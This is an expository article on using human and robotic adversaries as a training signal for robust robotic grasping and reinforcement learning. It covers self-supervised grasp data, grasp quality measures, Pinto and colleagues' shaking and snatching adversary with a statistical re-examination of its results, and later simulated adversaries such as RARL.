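# Human and robotic adversaries as a training signal for robust grasping

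## Learning to grasp by trial and error, before 2016

Robotic grasping means closing a robot's hand on an object, lifting it and holding on while the arm moves. From 2016 on, several research groups trained a robot, the learner, to grasp by giving it an adversary, which may be a second robot arm, a simulated agent or a person. The adversary tries to shake, pull or push the object out of the learner's grip. If the object comes loose, the grasp counts as a failure, and the learner becomes less likely to choose it again. Robots could already learn to grasp without an adversary, by trying tens or hundreds of thousands of times and checking after each try whether they had picked something up. Researchers added the adversary because this check was too easy to pass.

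### A point and an angle

The simplest common robot hand is the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that slide toward each other. If the gripper always comes straight down onto a table, three numbers define a grasp: the position (x, y) of the point midway between the fingers, and the hand's angle of rotation θ about the vertical. Roboticists call this planar grasping. Half a turn only swaps the two fingers, so θ only needs to run from 0° to 180°. Planar grasping excludes many possible grasps, such as those that reach in from the side, but it reduces choosing a grasp to picking a point and a direction on a camera image.

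*Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015) developed the method that later experiments with adversaries adopted. It treats grasping as a classification problem because most objects offer many good grasps, and a network trained to output a single triple (x, y, θ) may average two of them and propose a point where there is nothing to hold. Pinto and Gupta cut square patches out of the camera image, each one and a half times the size of the gripper's fingertips, and trained a convolutional network to give every patch 18 scores, one for each angle from 0° to 170° in steps of 10°. Each score estimates the chance that the gripper will succeed if it closes at the centre of the patch at that angle. To pick something up, the robot samples many patches and carries out the grasp with the highest score. Each real attempt tests one patch at one angle, so training corrects only that score.

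### Fifty thousand tries

A network like this needs examples of grasps that worked and grasps that failed. Earlier researchers had people mark good grasps on photographs, and the largest such collection held about a thousand images. Pinto and Gupta saw two problems with marking grasps by hand. People cannot mark every workable grasp, so an unmarked spot may still be a good one. People also tend to mark the handle of a cup, although a robot could hold the cup in several other places.

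Their alternative was self-supervised grasping, in which the robot labels its own attempts using its sensors. Baxter, a two-armed research robot, stood at a table with objects scattered on it. It picked a random point near an object and a random angle, closed the gripper, raised the hand by 20 cm and read the gripper's force sensor. If the sensor registered an object, the attempt counted as a success. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table. In 700 hours, Baxter made 50,567 attempts with 150 objects. Of the 40,287 random attempts in the training data, 8 percent succeeded. The success rate rose to 38 percent when a network trained on those attempts guided the hand. In the final tests, the robot lifted new objects in 66 percent of attempts and familiar objects in new positions in 73 percent.

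Google then did the same thing on a larger scale. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts. Their network used new camera images to correct the hand's path two to five times a second on the way down. In a test of 100 attempts on a bin of new objects, the robot failed 20 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a version trained on the same data that chose a grasp at the start and made no corrections. More training data also reduced failures. When the robot had to empty a bin, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed in 47.5 percent of the first 30 grasps, and one trained on all of them failed in 17.5 percent.

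### What the sensor misses

These experiments tested whether the gripper held something at one moment, but not how well it held it. A grasp by Baxter counted as a success if the robot's sensor registered an object after the lift. Google's robots succeeded if their fingers had stopped more than 1 cm apart, which meant that something was between them. That test missed thin objects, so the robots also photographed the bin before and after letting go, and a difference between the two pictures counted as a success too.

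If a gripper closes 3 cm from one end of a rod that is 30 cm long and weighs 300 grams, the rod's centre of mass lies 12 cm from the fingers. Gravity then twists the rod in the grip with a torque of about 0.35 newton-metres, and only the friction of the finger pads resists. In a slow lift, the friction may be just enough, so the sensor registers an object and the try is recorded as a success. But if the arm accelerates upward at half the acceleration of gravity, the torque rises by half, the pads slip, and the rod swings down and drops. A grip at the middle of the rod would have almost no torque to resist, yet the sensor registers the same result for both grips. *Grasp quality measures* (Roa and Suárez, 2014), a review of ways to rate grasps, includes the distance from the centre of the contacts to the centre of mass, because weight and inertia disturb a grasp least when that distance is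 small.

A label that accepts poor grasps along with good ones is weak. Pinto and Gupta noticed this in their own tests, when a toy gun slipped out of a grasp that had counted as successful. Levine and colleagues remarked that their flexible gripper coped well with odd shapes but held them loosely. A later simulation in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the harm from a weak label depends on the object. A robot trained only on its own lifts picked up a stick in 50 percent of tests, but still held it in only 18 percent after a push in a random direction. For a half-nut, which could be held firmly at its curved parts, the figures were 40 and 36 percent.

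More data does not make up for weak labels. Training on 800,000 attempts lets a network estimate more precisely the chance that the gripper will hold something, but no sensor in these experiments measured whether the object would stay in the gripper if jolted.

### Calculating a good grasp

The older way to assess how well a hand holds an object was to calculate it. This analytic approach dominated the field until about 2000, according to *Data-Driven Grasp Synthesis* (Bohg, Morales and colleagues, 2013). It starts from the contacts between the fingers and the object. Each contact can press on the surface and, through friction, drag on it, producing a range of forces and torques. Engineers call a force and a torque together a wrench. A grasp has force closure if its contacts can jointly produce a wrench in any direction, so the fingers can in principle resist a push or twist in any direction.

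Force closure is a yes-or-no property, so a planner that must choose among many grasps also needs a numerical score, called a grasp quality measure. The most widely used is epsilon. Weisz and Allen (2012), in *Pose Error Robust Grasping from Contact Wrench Space Metrics*, define it as the radius of the largest ball, centred on zero, that fits inside the set of wrenches the contacts can produce. Epsilon is therefore the size of the smallest disturbance that could break the grasp when applied in the worst possible direction. The analytic tradition thus already included a worst-case opponent, but only as part of the mathematics.

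The measure did poorly on real robots. *Human-Guided Grasp Measures Improve Grasp Robustness on Physical Robot*, a 2010 conference paper by Balasubramanian, Xu and colleagues, compared grasps from two sources for a three-fingered hand and nine household objects. GraspIt!, a planning program, searched for grasps with high scores on such measures, while seven volunteers took hold of the robot's arm and guided the hand into place. The robot tried each grasp five times, each time lifting the object and swinging it vigorously in circles. The volunteers' grasps for lifting held the object in 91 percent of trials and the planner's in 77 percent. For a coil of wire, the figures were 95 percent and 32 percent. Yet the planner's grasps had a better mean epsilon, 0.19 against 0.10. The same group's journal article, *Physical Human Interactive Guidance* (2012), made the method better known, and researchers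 on adversaries later cited the article.

One weakness of the comparison is that volunteers could lift and shake the arm themselves and withdraw a grasp they disliked, although they withdrew fewer than one in twenty. The comparison also does not separate the effect of shaking from that of placement error, which arises because a robot never puts its fingers exactly where the planner intended. Weisz and Allen tested placement error alone. They shifted objects by up to 10 mm and turned them by up to 20°, then had the robot lift them 3 cm without shaking. The grasps with the highest epsilon succeeded in 67 percent of trials, and grasps chosen for their tolerance of misplacement succeeded in 91 percent.

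Misplaced objects cannot fully explain why grasp quality measures predict real outcomes poorly. Goins, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Grasp Metrics*, positioned the objects with great care and shook 522 grasps ten times each. They then tested how often each measure ranked a grasp that survived at least eight shakes above one that did not. Epsilon was right 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A cruder measure, based on how closely the hand surrounds the object, was right 79 percent of the time. The problem persisted in *Bayesian optimization for robust robotic grasping using a sensorized compliant hand* (2024), where grasps optimised in simulation for various quality measures held in only 5 to 9 of 15 real lifts.

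Bohg and colleagues explain the reason in terms of mechanics. Force closure establishes that some balance of forces exists, but whether a grasp stays stable after a knock depends on friction, flexing and slip, which the models simplify or leave out. The calculation also requires the robot to know the object's shape, weight and surface, which it usually does not in a kitchen. Researchers therefore turned to learning from real attempts. *Robotic Grasping from Classical to Modern* (2022), a survey, concludes that learned methods substantially outperform the analytic ones once they have enough data. However, the analytic measures were at least meant to assess whether a grasp would withstand a disturbance, which the sensor labels of 2015 did not record.

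### Hard examples and rival networks

Shaking every object after every lift would have been one way to test whether the grasp was secure. The researchers who built the first grasping adversary went further and used a learned disturbance, an idea they took from two sources in machine learning.

The older of them is hard-example mining. A program that looks for faces in photographs must reject a huge number of image regions that contain no face, and most are so easy to reject that training on them achieves nothing. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector on a small random set of background regions, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the training set and trained it again. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) adapted this loop to modern networks. At every training step, the program measures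 its error on thousands of regions and trains only on those with the largest errors.

Pinto and Gupta had already used a form of hard-example mining with Baxter. After the random tries, they had the robot attempt grasps that the network predicted would succeed, and the ones that failed were hard examples. About 2,000 of these tries raised the network's accuracy at predicting the outcome of a grasp from 76.9 to 79.3 percent, a larger gain than 20,000 random tries had produced. Two further rounds raised it only to 79.5 percent. This kind of mining can collect only the mistakes that the labels expose. The grip at the end of the rod is not collected as a hard example, because the sensor records it as a success unless something makes the grasp fail first.

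The other source was a method for generating images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve in response to the other. Training alternates between the two networks, so each faces an opponent that keeps changing. If the image-making network trains too long without an update to its opponent, it may produce only a few different images.

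Both contests are close to zero-sum games, which *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines as games in which the players' costs always add up to zero, so whatever one gains the other loses. In an invented example, the learner can grip a hammer either at its balance point, which is smooth wood, or at the end of the handle, which is rubber. The adversary can shake or pull. In each of ten rounds, the learner scores +1 if the hammer stays in the hand and −1 if it falls. The table gives the learner's total; the adversary's is the same number with the sign reversed.

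| | Adversary shakes | Adversary pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Learner grips the balance point | +6 (holds 8 of 10) | +4 (holds 7 of 10) |
| Learner grips the rubber handle | −6 (holds 2 of 10) | +8 (holds 9 of 10) |

Suppose a coin toss decides between shaking and pulling. The balance point then earns +5 on average and the handle +1, a difference of 4. An adversary that sees the grip and picks the more damaging attack will pull when the learner holds the balance point and shake when it holds the handle, so the scores become +4 and −6, a difference of 10. The better grip is the same in both cases, but the larger difference is far easier to learn from. The learner's best plan is to choose the grip whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the minimax principle. The table also shows that a learner trained only against pulling will prefer the rubber handle, and will lose the hammer the first time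 an opponent shakes it.

In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) set up grasping as a repeated zero-sum game between two networks. One network chose the grasps, and the other moved a robot arm to shake the object or snatch it away.

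## A robot arm that shakes and snatches the object, 2016

Pinto and colleagues ran their game on Baxter, the two-armed robot that had made the 50,000 earlier tries. They wanted more reliable labels and fewer tries. The labels should improve because surviving an attack is a harder test of a grasp than a force sensor reading, and the robot should need fewer tries if it learns more from each one. Reducing the number of tries mattered because real robots are slow, and Baxter had managed about 72 tries an hour in the earlier experiment. Pinto's thesis, *Data Centric Robot Learning* (2019), presents adversaries as one way to make efficient use of the little data that robots can collect.

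In robust control, a branch of control theory, engineers already treated nature as a worst-case opponent and looked for controllers that would stay safe against it. Pinto and colleagues also trained the opponent, so it could find new weaknesses as the learner corrected old ones.

### Shaking and snatching

In the first version of the game, the arm that holds the object also tries to shake it loose. The adversary picks one of five hand orientations and one of three shaking directions, for 15 possible attacks. Every shake has a frequency of 2 hertz and an amplitude of 25 mm, so the adversary cannot choose how hard to shake.

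This shake is fairly gentle. If the hand follows a smooth sine wave, its peak acceleration is (2π × 2)² × 0.025, or about 3.9 metres per second squared, which is 40 percent of the acceleration of gravity. An object shaken vertically therefore loads the fingers with at most 1.4 times its weight, so the choice of orientation may account for much of the shake's ability to dislodge objects. Turning the hand changes the direction of gravity relative to the grip, and a grip that can carry an object straight up may let it swing or slide when the hand is on its side.

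In the second version, Baxter's other arm tries to take the object away. It makes a push grasp, in which the open hand moves forward until the object lies between its fingers, then closes and pulls. The adversary chooses among nine points and four angles, which gives 36 possible attacks. It does not control the arm that holds the object. The learner chooses one grasp per round and cannot tighten its grip or move away during the attack.

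A failed snatch is harder to interpret than a failed shake. Shaking always disturbs the object, but a snatching hand can miss it or slip off an edge, and then the learner wins the round even if its grasp is poor. The snatching arm must therefore also learn to grasp to be a useful opponent.

The attacks were also limited to these fixed sets of actions. Duan and colleagues later used a person as the adversary, who can use knowledge of the object to decide where to push.

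Baxter's gripper can press with up to 35 newtons, but Pinto and colleagues cut the force to 7 newtons while collecting data with the adversary so that its attacks would succeed more often. If attacks almost never worked, the adversary would have almost no successes to learn from, and the learner would get nearly the same label for every object it lifted. As a rough estimate, assuming a coefficient of friction of 0.5, two fingers pressing with 7 newtons can hold up at most 2 × 0.5 × 7 = 7 newtons, the weight of about 700 grams. At 35 newtons they could hold up 3.5 kg, more than the 2.2 kg the arm can carry.

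### Taking turns

Both players are convolutional networks based on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, but with a smaller final layer. Their image filters start out pretrained on ordinary photographs. The learner scores grasps the same way Pinto and Gupta's system does. The adversary receives the image patch around the learner's grasp point, rotated so that the fingers always have the same orientation, and estimates the chance that each attack will dislodge the object.

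The patch comes from the picture taken before the grasp, so the adversary has no information about how the object hangs or whether it has already slipped. It can learn only general patterns, for example that a long shape comes loose under a sideways shake when the fingers hold it near one end.

Training against the shaking adversary went as follows:

1. The learner trained alone on about 40,000 of the earlier tries, with the force sensor's labels.
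2. The learner then grasped objects, and the arm shook each one it lifted in a random way. The adversary trained on the results.
3. The learner trained on the same tries, but with labels that took the adversary's estimates into account.
4. The learner grasped again, and the adversary answered each successful lift with the shake it rated most likely to work. The adversary trained on the new results first, and the learner after it. This step then repeated.

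In step 4, the learner chose its grasps at random in proportion to their scores, so it also tried some that looked mediocre. The adversary, however, always used the attack with the highest score. This gave the learner the hardest test the adversary could find, but an attack that happened to fail in the random round might never be tried again.

The shaking phase lasted three rounds and 9,000 grasp attempts. The learner held the object in 2,400 of them, or 27 percent, a low rate that Pinto and colleagues attribute to the random element in its choices. The adversary shook the object loose in 500 of those grasps, about one in five. The resulting learner then faced the snatching arm for two rounds and 2,000 attempts. It held the object in 700 of them, and the other arm dislodged it in 200 of those. Across both phases, the adversaries contested about 3,100 grasps and broke 700.

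### How the adversary changes the label

With the force sensor alone, the training target for a grasp was 1 if the object came up and 0 if it did not. Pinto and colleagues kept the 0 for failed lifts and replaced the 1 with

target = 1 − α × (highest predicted chance that an attack succeeds)

Here α is the adversary weight. At α = 0, the adversary has no influence. At α = 1, a grasp that the adversary is certain to break is worth the same as one that never lifted the object.

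The formula implements a more general objective. Let Lp be the learner's loss, which is 0 if the lift succeeds and 1 if it fails, and let La be the adversary's loss, which is 0 if the attack succeeds and 1 if the object stays in the hand. The adversary adjusts its network to minimise La. The learner adjusts its own to minimise Lp − α·La, which rewards both a successful lift and a failed attack. The attack happens after the lift and cannot change Lp, so minimising La also maximises the learner's total loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

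The target depends on the adversary's prediction, not the result of the actual shake. A single shake tests one of 15 attacks once, while the prediction draws on the results of many attacks on similar-looking grasps. A poor grasp that survived by luck can therefore still get a low target. Two grasps that both lifted the object can also get different targets, which the force sensor could not provide.

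However, the adversary's mistakes pass into the learner's labels, and they tend to be overestimates, because the highest of 15 uncertain estimates is usually too high. If every shake had a 20 percent chance of success and the estimates were spread evenly between 10 and 30 percent, the highest of the 15 would average about 29 percent. This error could be larger for the snatching adversary, which had 36 estimates and only 700 contested grasps to learn from.

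Two grasps with invented numbers illustrate the effect of α. Grasp A lifts the object 90 percent of the time, but the adversary's best attack dislodges it 80 percent of the time. Grasp B lifts the object 70 percent of the time, and the best attack dislodges it 10 percent of the time. After many tries, the network's score for a grasp approaches the average target, which is the chance of a lift multiplied by (1 − α × the chance that the attack dislodges the object). At α = 0.5, this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54 for A and 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.665 for B.

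| Adversary weight α | Expected target, grasp A | Expected target, grasp B | Learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.68 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.665 | B |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.63 | B |

The ranking flips at α = 0.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.31. At α = 1, the expected target is the chance that the robot lifts the object and then keeps hold of it through the attack. The best α depends on what the robot does after the lift. A robot that moves light parcels slowly from a belt to a bin should prefer grasp A, since nothing will pull at the parcel. Pinto and colleagues do not report the α they used, so we don't know how strongly the adversary influenced their learner.

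In this example, the more secure grasp is worse at plain lifting. If real objects behaved that way, training against an adversary would lower the learner's score in a test without attacks.

### Ten new objects

Pinto and colleagues tested the networks without attacks, on ten objects that the robot had never handled, including soft, heavy and awkwardly shaped ones. Each network got ten tries at each object, and a try succeeded if the robot lifted the object 30 cm off the table. For comparison, they trained a baseline network without an adversary on 56,000 tries, 16,000 more than the adversarial learner had started with.

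The test had two sets of conditions. In the first, the gripper pressed with only 7 newtons and had no rubber on its fingers, and the network scored 128 patches of the image before it chose a grasp. In the second, the gripper pressed as hard as it could, its fingers had rubber pads, and the network scored ten times as many patches. The table gives the number of successful lifts in ten tries. "Snatch" is the learner trained first against shaking and then against snatching.

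| Object | Low force: baseline | Low force: shake | Low force: snatch | Full force: baseline | Full force: shake | Full force: snatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis pack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand tool | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Water gun 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Slingy box | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plush toy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Turtle toy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
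| Water gun 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Soap bottle | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Foam bottle | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total of 100** | **47** | **58** | **65** | **68** | **80** | **82** |

Plain lifting improved, so for most of these objects, more secure grasps were also better for lifting. The improvement was gradual. At low force, the learner scored 43 percent at the first of three checkpoints in the shaking phase, which was below the baseline, then 52 and 58 percent at the next two. Its score fell to 55 percent at the first checkpoint against the snatching arm and finished at 65 percent.

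Two water guns account for half of the low-force gain. At low force, the baseline lifted them in 8 of 20 tries, and the learner trained against both adversaries lifted them in 17. At full force, the baseline lifted them 8 times and the learner 16. A weak label should do the most harm with objects like toy guns, one of which slipped from Baxter's grip in the earlier tests, because a grip on the barrel leaves much of the weight hanging to one side.

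On some objects, the networks' results did not differ. Every network failed to lift the ring toy at 7 newtons and succeeded at full force, so friction decided the outcome and the choice of grasp hardly mattered. At full force, the baseline already lifted four of the ten objects every time, so the adversarial learner could not improve on those.

The baseline did better with the hand tool, lifting it in all ten tries at full force, while the learner trained against shaking lifted it in six. Perhaps the adversary's labels led the learner to avoid a grip that lifted the tool well, as α does with grasp A in the invented example. Ten tries are too few to tell. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which concerns robot policies generated with language models, gives overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals of 72 to 100 percent for ten successes out of ten and 31 to 83 percent for six. If both networks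 were equally good with the hand tool, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 times in 100, so one such split among the ten objects tested is not surprising. The learner that was then trained against the snatching arm also scored six, but it was developed from the same network, so its score only partly confirms the first.

### How much of the gain could be chance

The totals are more reliable than the scores for single objects, but chance can still shift a result from 100 tries considerably. For a success rate near one half, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test suite for robots, gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for 10 tries and 10 points for 100.

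Tries on the same object are also not independent. A network that has found a good place to hold the soap bottle will probably choose it again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, describes the same problem with exam questions that share a reading passage. If the answers within a passage always agreed, each passage would amount to a single observation. Treating every question as independent may make the margin of error too narrow.

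For each comparison, the next table therefore gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two networks were equally good, calculated in two ways. The first uses a test that treats all tries as independent. The second uses a paired t-test on the ten objects, which measures how consistently one network outperforms the other from object to object.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Probability if tries are independent | Probability with ten objects as the units |
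|---|---|---|---|
| Low force, shake at second checkpoint (52) against baseline (47) | 5 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Low force, shake (58) against baseline (47) | 11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Low force, snatch (65) against shake (58) | 7 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Low force, snatch (65) against baseline (47) | 18 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Full force, shake (80) against baseline (68) | 12 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Full force, snatch (82) against baseline (68) | 14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
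| Full force, snatch (82) against shake (80) | 2 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

Chance easily explains the gaps between 47 and 52 percent and between 80 and 82 percent. The two-point gap comes entirely from two extra lifts of the turtle toy. Only the gap between 47 and 65 percent is hard to dismiss as chance on both calculations. The further gain from 58 to 65 percent is small but consistent, since six objects were each lifted one or two more times and none was lifted fewer times.

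The comparison in Pinto and colleagues' abstract, 82 percent against 68, looks solid if the tries are independent but not if the objects are the units. How convincing it is depends largely on one object, the hand tool. Without it, the probability calculated with objects as the units would fall from 0.14 to about 0.02. That is no reason to leave the hand tool out, since a robot will meet other objects like it.

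The low-force test is more informative than the full-force test, in which too many objects were already easy to grasp. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) aimed for tasks that its robots would complete about half the time, because differences between policies are clearest at that success rate.

The experiment was small by current standards. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Physical AI* that it takes about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 60 and 70 percent with the usual reliability. Testing both policies from the same starting situations can reduce that number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs for a difference of twenty percentage points. The Toyota team ran 50 real trials per task for each policy and condition, in random order,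 and hid which policy was running during the tests.

Pinto and colleagues did not describe how they placed the objects or whether the operator knew which network was running. They also reported only one trained network for each condition, so the tests cannot separate the effect of the adversary from chance variation between training runs. They did state what counted as a success, how many tries they made and the scores for each object, without which the problem with the hand tool would not be visible. According to Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, robotics papers commonly give a success rate with little or none of this information.

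### A test without an opponent

Training against attacks improved lifting, but Pinto and colleagues never measured whether the final grasps could resist an attack. They did not shake the ten test objects after the lift or let the other arm pull at them. Popular accounts overlooked this distinction. For example, Gizmodo's *This Toy-Stealing Jerk Robot Will Teach Other Bots How to Hold Things* (2017) said the research would give robots a solid grip.

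During training, the adversary dislodged 21 percent of the objects it shook and 29 percent of those it tried to snatch, but these are totals over all rounds, so they don't show whether the learner lost fewer objects as training went on. Even a falling rate would be ambiguous. The grasps might have become more secure, or the learner might only have moved to grasps that this adversary had not yet learned to break. Testing the grasps against a new adversary could distinguish these explanations. The lack of such a test also matters when engineers red-team robot policies.

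Pinto and colleagues also did not train a learner against random shakes throughout; they used random shakes only to give the adversary its first examples. Their results therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from the adversary's choices and how much from shaking the objects at all. Any shake after a lift makes the label stricter, whether or not a network chooses it. If a grip at the end of a rod fails under most of the 15 shakes, a random one exposes it nearly as well as the worst one. Choosing the shake helps most when a grasp is weak in only one or two directions. If just one of the 15 shakes breaks a grasp, random choice finds it about once in 15 tries, while a well-trained adversary finds it almost every time.

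### Rivals or collaborators

Pinto and colleagues also argued that two robots achieve more as adversaries than by collecting grasps side by side, as Google's arms had done. As evidence, they cited a low-force score of 52 percent after 6,000 adversarial tries, compared with 47 percent for the baseline after 16,000 additional ordinary tries. At the earlier pace of 72 tries an hour, those 16,000 tries would take about 220 hours.

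The paper's argument rests on a five-point gap that could easily be due to chance. Its data support a better comparison. By the end of training, the adversarial learner had made 11,000 tries beyond the initial 40,000, fewer than the baseline's 16,000, yet it led by 18 points. Those 11,000 tries were more useful in some way, but the adversary was not the only difference between the two learners.

The adversarial learner chose its own grasps, so it could correct its mistakes. This had already helped Baxter in the earlier experiment, which had no adversary. Pinto and Gupta had also found that the benefit of more data shrank after about 20,000 tries, so a baseline that went from 40,000 to 56,000 had little to gain from the extra data. Pinto and colleagues do not specify whether the network chose the baseline's additional grasps or they were random.

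The adversarial phases also added about 3,100 successful lifts to the 3,245 from the original random tries, nearly doubling the total. A fairer control would have let a learner choose its own grasps for the same 11,000 tries and then trained it on the plain force-sensor labels.

Most of the experiment used only one arm for each grasp. In the shaking phase, which raised the score from the baseline's 47 percent to 58, the arm that grasped the object also shook it. Only snatching needed two arms for one grasp, and it added another seven points. Two robots might have been most productive if each had grasped and shaken objects at its own table, but Pinto and colleagues did not try this.

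*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) took collaboration much further, with seven robots collecting 580,000 grasp attempts over several weeks. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end and 0 otherwise, which is as weak a signal as the old labels. The robots lifted 96 percent of objects they had not seen before. This figure is not comparable with Baxter's 82 percent, because the robots, the objects and the learning method were all different. But it shows that a laboratory with enough robots can reach a very high rate of successful lifts without an adversary.

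The robots in *QT-Opt* also handled disturbances differently. Baxter chose a grasp from one image and could not change it, so security depended entirely on that choice. The *QT-Opt* robots used a new camera image before every movement. They could nudge an object into a better position and try again if it slipped or something knocked it. Holding on through every shake matters less for a robot that can recover from a lost grip, unless the object must not fall.

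Robot fleets still mostly pool their data. Gao and colleagues, for example, describe a system in which sixteen two-armed robots share the data they collect and all receive the policy trained on it.

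## Learned adversaries in simulation, 2017 to 2022

Baxter's adversary made one choice per round, and only after the gripper had closed. From 2017 on, researchers moved this work into simulation, where falls and collisions do no damage, and let the adversary act throughout a task. Besides disturbing a completed grasp, it could now disturb the robot's own motion, for instance by pushing on a leg or altering the commands to a joint. It could also interfere with the robot's approach to the object, by blocking the robot's path or carrying the object away.

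### A contest at every step

These games use reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves by trial and reward. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, consists of many short steps. At each step the learner observes the state of the world, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, chooses an action that changes that state, and receives a numerical reward. The learner chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to raise the total reward over the episode. A learner can therefore give up some reward now to reach a better position later. Later rewards usually count for less, because the learner multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

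In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) added a second player, an adversary, to the reinforcement learning loop. At each step, the learner and the adversary observe the same state and act simultaneously, and both actions affect the next state. The learner then receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes the game zero-sum.

The method, RARL for short, was meant to deal with simulator error, unlike the grasping games. A simulator never gets friction and mass exactly right, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Pinto and colleagues took from robust control the idea that such an error acts like an extra force. If a robot has learned to hold up a 1 kg load and the real load is 1.2 kg, the effect on its motors is the same as an extra downward pull of about 2 newtons on the 1 kg load. A robot that can cope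 with any pull of that size is prepared for the heavier load, even if the load was never varied in training.

The designers decide where the adversary may push and how hard. In RARL, for example, it pushed on the feet of a two-legged walker or on the pole of a pendulum mounted on a cart. The limit on its force works similarly to the adversary weight in the 2016 game. With no force, the method reduces to ordinary training. As the limit rises, training concentrates on a smaller and smaller share of the worst possible episodes, until learning becomes unstable.

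The learner network trained against a fixed adversary network, then the adversary trained against a fixed learner, and the cycle repeated. The learner could have memorised the adversary's pushes if the adversary had never changed.

### Running, hopping and balancing

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, none of which involved grasping. One task was to keep a pole upright on a cart. In the other four, simple jointed bodies had to run, swim, hop or walk. For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies from different random starting points and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary.

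Averaged over the 50 policies, RARL earned more reward than the baseline on all four movement tasks, even when nothing disturbed the body during the test. The best policies from each method were much closer in reward. On the running body, RARL's best policy scored 5,444 and the baseline's scored 5,093. On the walker, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. The two methods tied on the pole, and RARL was about 1 percent behind on swimming and hopping. Much of RARL's average gain therefore came from having fewer training runs that ended badly.

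"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also included a test that the 2016 experiment lacked, in which a new adversary was trained against each finished policy while that policy stayed frozen. The RARL policies performed better than the ordinary ones, but the new adversary pushed in the same places as the old one, so the test favoured policies that had trained against such pushes. Changing the body's mass and the friction was a more demanding test, because neither had varied in training. RARL's policies kept more of their reward in most combinations, which supports the idea that adversarial forces can substitute for modelling errors during training.

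The adversary also learned when to push. If the cart stood still and the pole leaned, it pushed the pole further over. If the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up more and might run out of track. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down. Baxter's adversary could not exploit timing in this way.

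The ordinary policies had trained without any disturbance, so it remained unclear, as in 2016, how much of the gain random pushes could have produced.

### Interfering with the joints

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, applied the method to robots that handle objects. They distinguish internal disturbances, which arise in the robot's own joints when a motor is in poor condition, from external ones, which come from another robot or a person. For an internal disturbance, the joints receive

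a = â + α × ā

where â is the learner's action and ā the adversary's, each between −1 and 1 for every joint. The α in this formula sets the strength of the disturbance and is not the adversary weight of the 2016 game. At α = 0.6, an adversary that opposes a full-strength command of 1 reduces it to 0.4. It turns a half-strength command of 0.5 into −0.1, so the joint moves slightly the wrong way.

A robot claw had to turn a three-armed object through 180° within 40 steps. The learner and the adversary trained alternately for 20,000 episodes each, with α at 0.6. Of the many values Jian and colleagues tried, this one gave both the most robust learner and the most damaging adversary. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy for 20,000 episodes without disturbance.

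In simulation, the ordinary and adversarially trained policies both coped with the adversary when its strength, α, was below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the adversarially trained policy kept its high reward while the ordinary one failed. Above 0.8, both failed, so adversarial training did not protect the policy far beyond the strength used in training.

Jian and colleagues then ran the policies on a real claw without further training. The table gives the percentage of successful turns, with 50 attempts per setting.

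| Disturbance | Policy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Adversarially trained | 100 | 98 | 94 | 92 |
| Random | Ordinary | 100 | 88 | 82 | 38 |
| Adversary | Adversarially trained | 100 | 86 | 4 | 2 |
| Adversary | Ordinary | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, the ordinary policy succeeded in 88 percent of attempts under random disturbance and in 2 percent against the adversary, with the same limit on the disturbance. Random pushes largely cancel out over an episode. If a new random value between −1 and 1 is drawn at each of the 40 steps, the average is typically within about 0.1 of zero. An adversary can push the same way at every step, so choosing the disturbance can matter far more in a long episode than it did for Baxter's single shakes.

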